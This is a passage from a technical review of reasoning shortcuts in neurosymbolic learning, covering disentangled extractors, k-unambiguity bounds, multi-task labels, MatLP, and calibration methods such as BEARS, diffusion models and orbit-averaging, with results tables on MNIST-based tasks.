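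Marconato and colleagues measured the effect in 2023 on the parity task and on MNIST-Addition with all 100 digit pairs. The unrestricted models described earlier learned a shortcut in 100% of cases on the parity task and in 82.9% to 100% on MNIST-Addition, depending on the system. Among disentangled models, the share was 0% for every system on both tasks. Each figure covers 30 models with a likelihood of at least 0.95. The count predicts this result, because the identity is the only mapping left. The figures do not show how often disentangled models failed to reach that likelihood, since the researchers kept only the successful runs.

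The developer has to know which part of the input belongs to which concept, which is easy for two digits side by side. In the driving task, if the red-light output received only the traffic lights and the pedestrian output received only the people, the rule "pedestrian or red light" would have no shortcuts across the four scenes. The empty road would force both outputs to be false when their object is absent, and the scenes with only one of the two would then force each output to be true when its object is present. But separating the people from the rest of a street scene requires a detector that already recognises people.

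### When one shared classifier is enough

Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023) found a condition on the rules under which a shared classifier learns the right concepts, and Marconato and colleagues restate it in the 2026 overview. Suppose that the extractor applies one classifier to k parts of the input, such as k digit images. The rules are k-unambiguous if repeating one value k times never gives the same label as repeating another value k times:

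$$\beta_K(a, \ldots, a) \neq \beta_K(b, \ldots, b) \quad \text{whenever } a \neq b$$

Adding two digits meets this condition, because the sums 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on up to 9 + 9 all differ. The parity of three bits also meets it, since 000 is even and 111 is odd, but the parity of two bits does not, since 00 and 11 are both even.

The condition limits the concept error. Suppose that the classifier reads a share e of all images of the digit a as b. If an input shows k independently chosen images of a, the classifier reads all of them as b with probability e to the power k, and the label is then wrong. A small label error therefore implies a limited concept error. With R_C for the probability of a wrong concept and R_Y for the probability of a wrong label, the result is

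$$R_C \le O\big(R_Y^{1/k}\big) \quad \text{as } R_Y \to 0$$

For two digits, a label error of 0.01% allows a concept error of about 1%, up to a constant factor. The number of training examples needed to guarantee a concept error below ε grows roughly as 1/ε^k, so halving the error for two digits (k = 2) takes about four times as many examples. The bound by He and Li described earlier requires only a fixed number of extra examples, but it assumes the extractor has already sorted the images into the right clusters.

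If the rules are k-ambiguous, a classifier can predict every label correctly while getting every concept wrong, as happens when it swaps 0 and 1 in the two-bit task.

The argument also holds only if some training inputs repeat a value. MNIST-EvenOdd uses ordinary addition, so its rule is 2-unambiguous, but none of its 16 training pairs contains the same digit twice. This is why its 35 shortcuts remain even with a shared classifier. In task A, adding two pairs removed all the shortcuts, and one of those pairs, 5 + 5 = 10, repeats a digit.

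### More combinations or more rules

Training on more digit pairs can remove shortcuts without any change to the model, and a developer can work out in advance which pairs to look for. MNIST-Half has the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4, which leave two shortcuts. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 removes both. The classifier must already read 0 correctly, so the new sum forces it to read 2 correctly, and the old sums then force it to read 3 and 4 correctly.

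New combinations help only if the rules give them labels that conflict with the shortcut. The driving task already includes all four scenes, so there are no new combinations to collect. In other tasks, the missing combinations, such as a pedestrian stepping out in front of a moving car, may be rare or dangerous to record.

The alternative is to edit the rules. In the overview, Marconato and colleagues suggest adding the concept "green light" to the driving rules, with the constraint that a light is never red and green at once. If a pedestrian crosses while the light is green, an extractor that swaps pedestrians and red lights would output a red and a green light together, which the new rule forbids. The rule has an effect only if the training data contain such scenes.

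The constraint excludes this simple swap, but an unrestricted extractor can get around it by not reporting the green light whenever there is a pedestrian. The constraint therefore works best together with an architecture or a label that determines how the extractor reads green lights.

Editing the rules also requires someone who knows the domain well enough to find a true and useful constraint. A wrong constraint can exclude the intended concepts. For instance, a rule that red and green lights never appear together would fail at a junction that shows red for one lane and green for another. In MNIST-Addition there is no sensible constraint to add, because the rule already defines addition completely.

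### Training on several tasks at once

A second label for the same concepts can do the work of an extra rule. In multi-task learning, the developer trains one extractor on T tasks, each with its own rules. Marconato and colleagues proved that the number of deterministic mappings that fit all the tasks is

$$\sum_{\alpha \in A} \mathbb{1}\Big\{ \bigwedge_{g \in \mathrm{supp}(G)} \bigwedge_{t=1}^{T} \beta_{K^{(t)}}(\alpha(g)) = \beta_{K^{(t)}}(g) \Big\}$$

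A mapping is optimal only if it gives the right label in every task, so minimising the average loss over the tasks is equivalent to training on one task that combines all their rules.

They tested this on MNIST-AddMul, which has only the digit pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3). The table gives F1 scores in per cent, averaged over ten runs with disentangled extractors.

| Training labels | DeepProbLog: labels | DeepProbLog: concepts | Semantic loss: labels | Semantic loss: concepts | Logic Tensor Networks: labels | Logic Tensor Networks: concepts |
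|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sum | 68.1 | 0.0 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 |
| product | 100.0 | 37.6 | 100.0 | 76.1 | 98.1 | 78.1 |
| both | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 |

None of the penalties in the 2023 experiments produced good concepts in all three systems, but training on both labels did. It also raised the label scores of DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks on this data from below 70 to at least 98.

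The two labels work together because each excludes the shortcuts that the other allows. With sums alone, the only shortcut reads 0 and 2 as 1, 1 as 0, and 3 as 4. It turns the pair (0, 2) into (1, 1), which has the right sum but the wrong product. With products alone, the classifier can read the 2 as any digit, but the sum 0 + 2 = 2 excludes the wrong readings. In the runs with products alone, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks never recognised one of the four digits, so their concept scores of 76.1 and 78.1 are close to three quarters.

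Sums and products do not always rule out reasoning shortcuts. Task A is an example, with a shared digit classifier trained on the pairs 3 + 2 and 4 + 5. The comparison label in the table records whether the left digit is larger than the right one.

| Labels | Readings of (3, 2) | Readings of (4, 5) | Mappings |
|---|---|---|---|
| sum | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| sum and comparison | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| sum and product | 2 | 2 | 4 |
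| sum, product and comparison | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sum and product of two numbers determine the numbers but not their order, so an extractor can swap 4 and 5, or 2 and 3, without changing either label. In MNIST-AddMul, digits that appear in several pairs fix the order, but no digit in task A appears in more than one pair. Any further label that ignores the order, such as the absolute difference, would leave the same four mappings. The comparison label depends on the order, so it removes the last three shortcuts.

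The extra labels can cost nearly as much to collect as concept annotations. Suppose each driving scene also had a label for what an ambulance should do in an emergency. The ambulance must stop exactly when there is a pedestrian, so this label would give the same information as a pedestrian annotation. The method is cheapest when the extra labels already exist for other reasons, as with recorded steering, braking and route data.

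### Changing how the rules reach the network

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, by Takemura and Inoue, keeps the data and changes the connection between the rules and the network. The method, MatLP, gives each elementary statement its own truth value between 0 and 1, for example "the rotated image is a 9". Matrices record which statements appear in which rule. If the conditions of a rule have the truth values w₁ to w_n, the rule applies to the degree

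$$\max\Big(0,\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i - (n-1)\Big)$$

MatLP encodes a constraint as a rule that derives an extra statement z, which must be false. The loss is the cross-entropy between the derived values and their targets, so it grows as the derived value of z moves closer to true.

Takemura and Inoue tested it on Li and colleagues' task, in which the 6s have no labels. The network has to learn them from one rule: if an image turned upside down is a 9, the image is a 6. Let p₉ be the probability that the rotated image is a 9 and p₆ the probability that the original is a 6. For this rule, the formula gives z = max(0, p₉ − p₆).

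Takemura and Inoue argue that their encoding forces each statement towards true or false, so the network can satisfy the rule only by recognising the digit. The formula does not support this, because z is 0 whenever p₆ is at least as large as p₉, including when both are 0.3 or when the network never predicts a rotated 9.

The gradients offer a better explanation. With p₉ = 0.1 and p₆ = 0, a small increase in p₆ lowers the MatLP loss as much as an equal decrease in p₉. Under the semantic loss for the same rule, −log(1 − p₉(1 − p₆)), the decrease in p₉ has ten times the effect of the increase in p₆. The semantic loss therefore pushes the network mainly towards never predicting a 9, while MatLP also pushes it towards predicting a 6.

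The results fit this account. All systems trained for five epochs on 10,000 examples. When the 6s were the unlabelled digit, MatLP recognised 92.3% of them, DeepStochLog, a system based on probabilistic grammars, recognised 97.7%, and the networks trained with DeepProbLog or the semantic loss recognised none. When the 9s were unlabelled, MatLP recognised 65.6% and DeepStochLog 96.2%. The method by Li and colleagues recognised none of the unlabelled digits in either test, although they had reported 97.7% for the 6s. Such large differences between papers suggest that the set-up matters a great deal.

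These tests concern trivial satisfaction of a rule. MNIST-Half is the relevant test for reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense. Takemura and Inoue extended it step by step with the sums 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4. The NeurASP system uses a logic solver to compute its gradients. The table gives digit accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

| System | Original four sums | With 0 + 2 | With 0 + 2 and 0 + 3 | With 0 + 2 and 0 + 4 | With all three |
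|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| Semantic loss | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 23.2 | 27.1 |
| NeurASP, digit pairs listed | 41.1 | 97.4 | 91.7 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| NeurASP, general addition rule | 41.0 | 41.1 | 91.5 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| MatLP | 41.1 | 68.3 | 80.1 | 81.8 | 99.5 |

Only the original four sums allow shortcuts. There are two, and under both the model reads 0 and 1 correctly and the other three digits incorrectly. Either would give an accuracy of about 41%, which is what MatLP and NeurASP scored. The new coupling therefore did not avoid a shortcut when one existed.

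In the other columns only the intended mapping fits, so the scores measure how well training finds it. MatLP improved steadily. DeepProbLog's failures cannot be shortcuts, because every mapping that fits the labels reads at least 0 and 1 correctly. A score of 19.1% is about what a classifier would get by giving every image the same label.

How the rules are written may explain part of the difference. For the sum 5, the listed NeurASP rules allow the digit pairs (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1). The MatLP rules in the paper's worked example allow only (2, 3), so they effectively label the digits in each training image. With these rules, MatLP would have more information than its competitors. Even within NeurASP, listing the pairs instead of using the general rule raised accuracy from 41.1% to 97.4% after the first added sum.

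MatLP had no general advantage either. In another test, the label was the remainder after dividing the sum of two digits by 9. With 25,600 training examples, MatLP classified 63.5% of the digits correctly, compared with 89.5% for DeepProbLog and 88.0% for the semantic loss. It was faster than DeepProbLog, taking 143 seconds instead of 3,132.

### Why independent predictions cannot express doubt

If the shortcuts cannot be removed, an extractor should not be certain of one reading. In the two-bit version of the parity task, the inputs are two images of a 0 or a 1, and the label indicates whether the digits differ. A shared classifier can fit the labels by reading both digits correctly or by swapping 0 and 1. When van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, trained 20 such models, all of them learned the labels, but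 11 learned the swap, and every model was confident in its reading.

A model that took account of both possibilities would give (1, 0) and (0, 1) a probability of 0.5 each when the digits differ. As noted earlier, DeepProbLog and the semantic loss normally predict the concepts independently, which makes this impossible. Let a be the probability that the left digit is a 1, and b the same for the right digit. To be certain that the digits differ, the model must give both remaining combinations a probability of 0:

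$$p(1,1) = ab = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad p(0,0) = (1-a)(1-b) = 0$$

The left equation requires a or b to be 0, and the right equation then requires the other to be 1. So the only solutions are complete certainty of (1, 0) or of (0, 1).

Van Krieken and colleagues prove more generally that an independent extractor can express a mixture of shortcuts only if, for every input, the possible readings agree on some concepts and include every combination of the others. The earlier mixture of "red light only" and "both" meets this condition because only the pedestrian is in doubt. The extractor can express every weighting of the readings only if there are at most two readings and they differ in only one concept.

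A more flexible extractor removes this limit but does not automatically become uncertain. Van Krieken and colleagues compared an independent model with a joint model, which gives each of the four digit pairs its own output, and an autoregressive model, which predicts one digit and then uses it to predict the other. They trained each model on either the usual label likelihood or a loss whose target spreads probability evenly over all pairs that fit the label. The calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The last column comes from a similar task without shortcuts, in which the label indicates whether at least one digit is a 0. All figures are percentages.

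| Model | Training loss | Label accuracy | Concept accuracy | Calibration error | Concept accuracy without shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| independent | label likelihood | 99.8 | 45.0 | 55.0 | 99.9 |
| joint | label likelihood | 99.7 | 53.6 | 45.0 | 69.3 |
| joint | even spread | 99.7 | 45.6 | 6.6 | 75.7 |
| autoregressive | label likelihood | 99.9 | 45.0 | 55.0 | 99.9 |
| autoregressive | even spread | 99.9 | 51.0 | 10.2 | 88.8 |

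Only the combination of a flexible model and the even-spread loss gave low calibration errors on the ambiguous task. Concept accuracy stayed near 50% because the data don't determine which reading is right, but the models were no longer overconfident. On the task without shortcuts, the same loss reduced the autoregressive model's concept accuracy from 99.9% to 88.8%, because it pushes the model towards uncertainty even about digits that the data do determine.

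### Ensembles and diffusion models

Marconato and colleagues introduced BEARS in 2024. It trains an ensemble of ordinary predictors and averages their concept predictions. Besides the label loss, its objective rewards disagreement between the members and high entropy of the concepts. If one member is certain of (1, 0) and another of (0, 1), each predicts the label perfectly, and their average is an even mixture of the two, which neither could express alone.

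Neurosymbolic diffusion models, from a separate 2025 paper by van Krieken's group, achieve this with one network. The network starts with all concepts hidden and fills them in over several steps, with each step depending on the concepts already filled in. For example, it may set the left digit to 1 or 0 with equal probability, then set the right digit to the opposite value. An entropy term in the loss makes the network less likely to settle on one reading.

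Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf compared both methods with their own, orbit-averaging. Their task uses single digits from 0 to 5 and three labels: one for 0, one for 1 and 2, and one for 3, 4 and 5. The labels identify 0 but leave the other digits ambiguous within their groups. The calibration errors run from 0 to 1.

| Method | Label accuracy | Calibration error, digit 0 | Calibration error, ambiguous digits |
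|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary model | 0.996 | 0.002 | 0.588 |
| BEARS, five models | 0.997 | 0.007 | 0.102 |
| BEARS, aggressive setting | 0.678 | 0.656 | 0.185 |
| diffusion model, 4 epochs | 0.993 | 0.008 | 0.049 |
| diffusion model, 40 epochs | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.021 |
| orbit-averaging | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.013 |

With suitable settings, both BEARS and the diffusion model greatly reduced overconfidence without losing label accuracy. The aggressive version of BEARS produced too much disagreement and made the model unreliable even on the unambiguous 0. The diffusion model was less dependable on a second task based on parity, where it failed in two of 20 runs.

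Orbit-averaging changes an ordinary model's predictions after training. It averages them over all relabellings that leave the label unchanged:

$$\bar{p}(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{|\Gamma|} \sum_{\pi \in \Gamma} p_\theta\big(\pi^{-1}(c) \mid x\big)$$

Γ is the set of these relabellings. If the model is 97% certain that an image shows a 5, averaging over the six ways to rearrange 3, 4 and 5 gives each of the three digits a probability of one third.

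The comparison favours this method because the developer supplies Γ directly, while BEARS and the diffusion model must learn the ambiguity through training. The task also has only one concept, so it does not test whether a model can represent dependencies between concepts. If the chosen relabellings are wrong, averaging can mix readings with different labels, which would show up as a drop in label accuracy on validation data. Relabellings that work only for the training combinations, such as the swap in MNIST-EvenOdd, need an ensemble or a flexible model instead.

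### Using doubt to choose annotations

Calibrated doubt does not correct the concepts, but it shows where a label would be useful. In the overview, Marconato and colleagues recommend choosing which examples or concepts to annotate, since complete annotation is so expensive. For an ensemble of r extractors, a natural measure of doubt about an image is the entropy of their average prediction:

$$\mathsf{H}\Big(\frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r} p_j(C \mid x)\Big)$$

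In MNIST-Half with its original sums, an ensemble covering all three mappings would agree on 0 and 1 and disagree on 2, 3 and 4. Annotating any one of those three digits leaves only the intended mapping. Random selection would take 1.5 annotated digits on average, because it sometimes picks a 0 or a 1.

MNIST-EvenOdd needs one annotated even digit and one annotated odd digit. Once a 4 is annotated, retraining would remove the doubt about all the even digits, so choosing by entropy would select an odd digit next. By calculation, this takes two annotated digits, about a quarter fewer than the average of 2.7 needed with random choice. In the driving task, annotators can skip every scene labelled "go" because it has only one possible reading.

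Choosing which concepts to annotate doesn't reduce the number of annotations needed if all the concepts are equally uncertain. For example, if the label is the parity of ten bits and a separate network predicts each bit, the developer must annotate nine bits, whichever nine they pick. Annotating each digit or bit also means labelling several images.

The entropy can also be low because all the predictors have learned the same shortcut. Predictors that fit the labels perfectly must agree if they have no shortcuts, but their agreement doesn't show that they have none. On MNIST-EvenOdd, the Logic Tensor Networks in the 2024 experiments consistently used only three of the ten digits. An ensemble of such models could agree on a wrong reading, and its entropy would not direct an annotator to the error. The disagreement term in BEARS is meant to prevent this, and annotating a few randomly chosen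 images would be a separate check.
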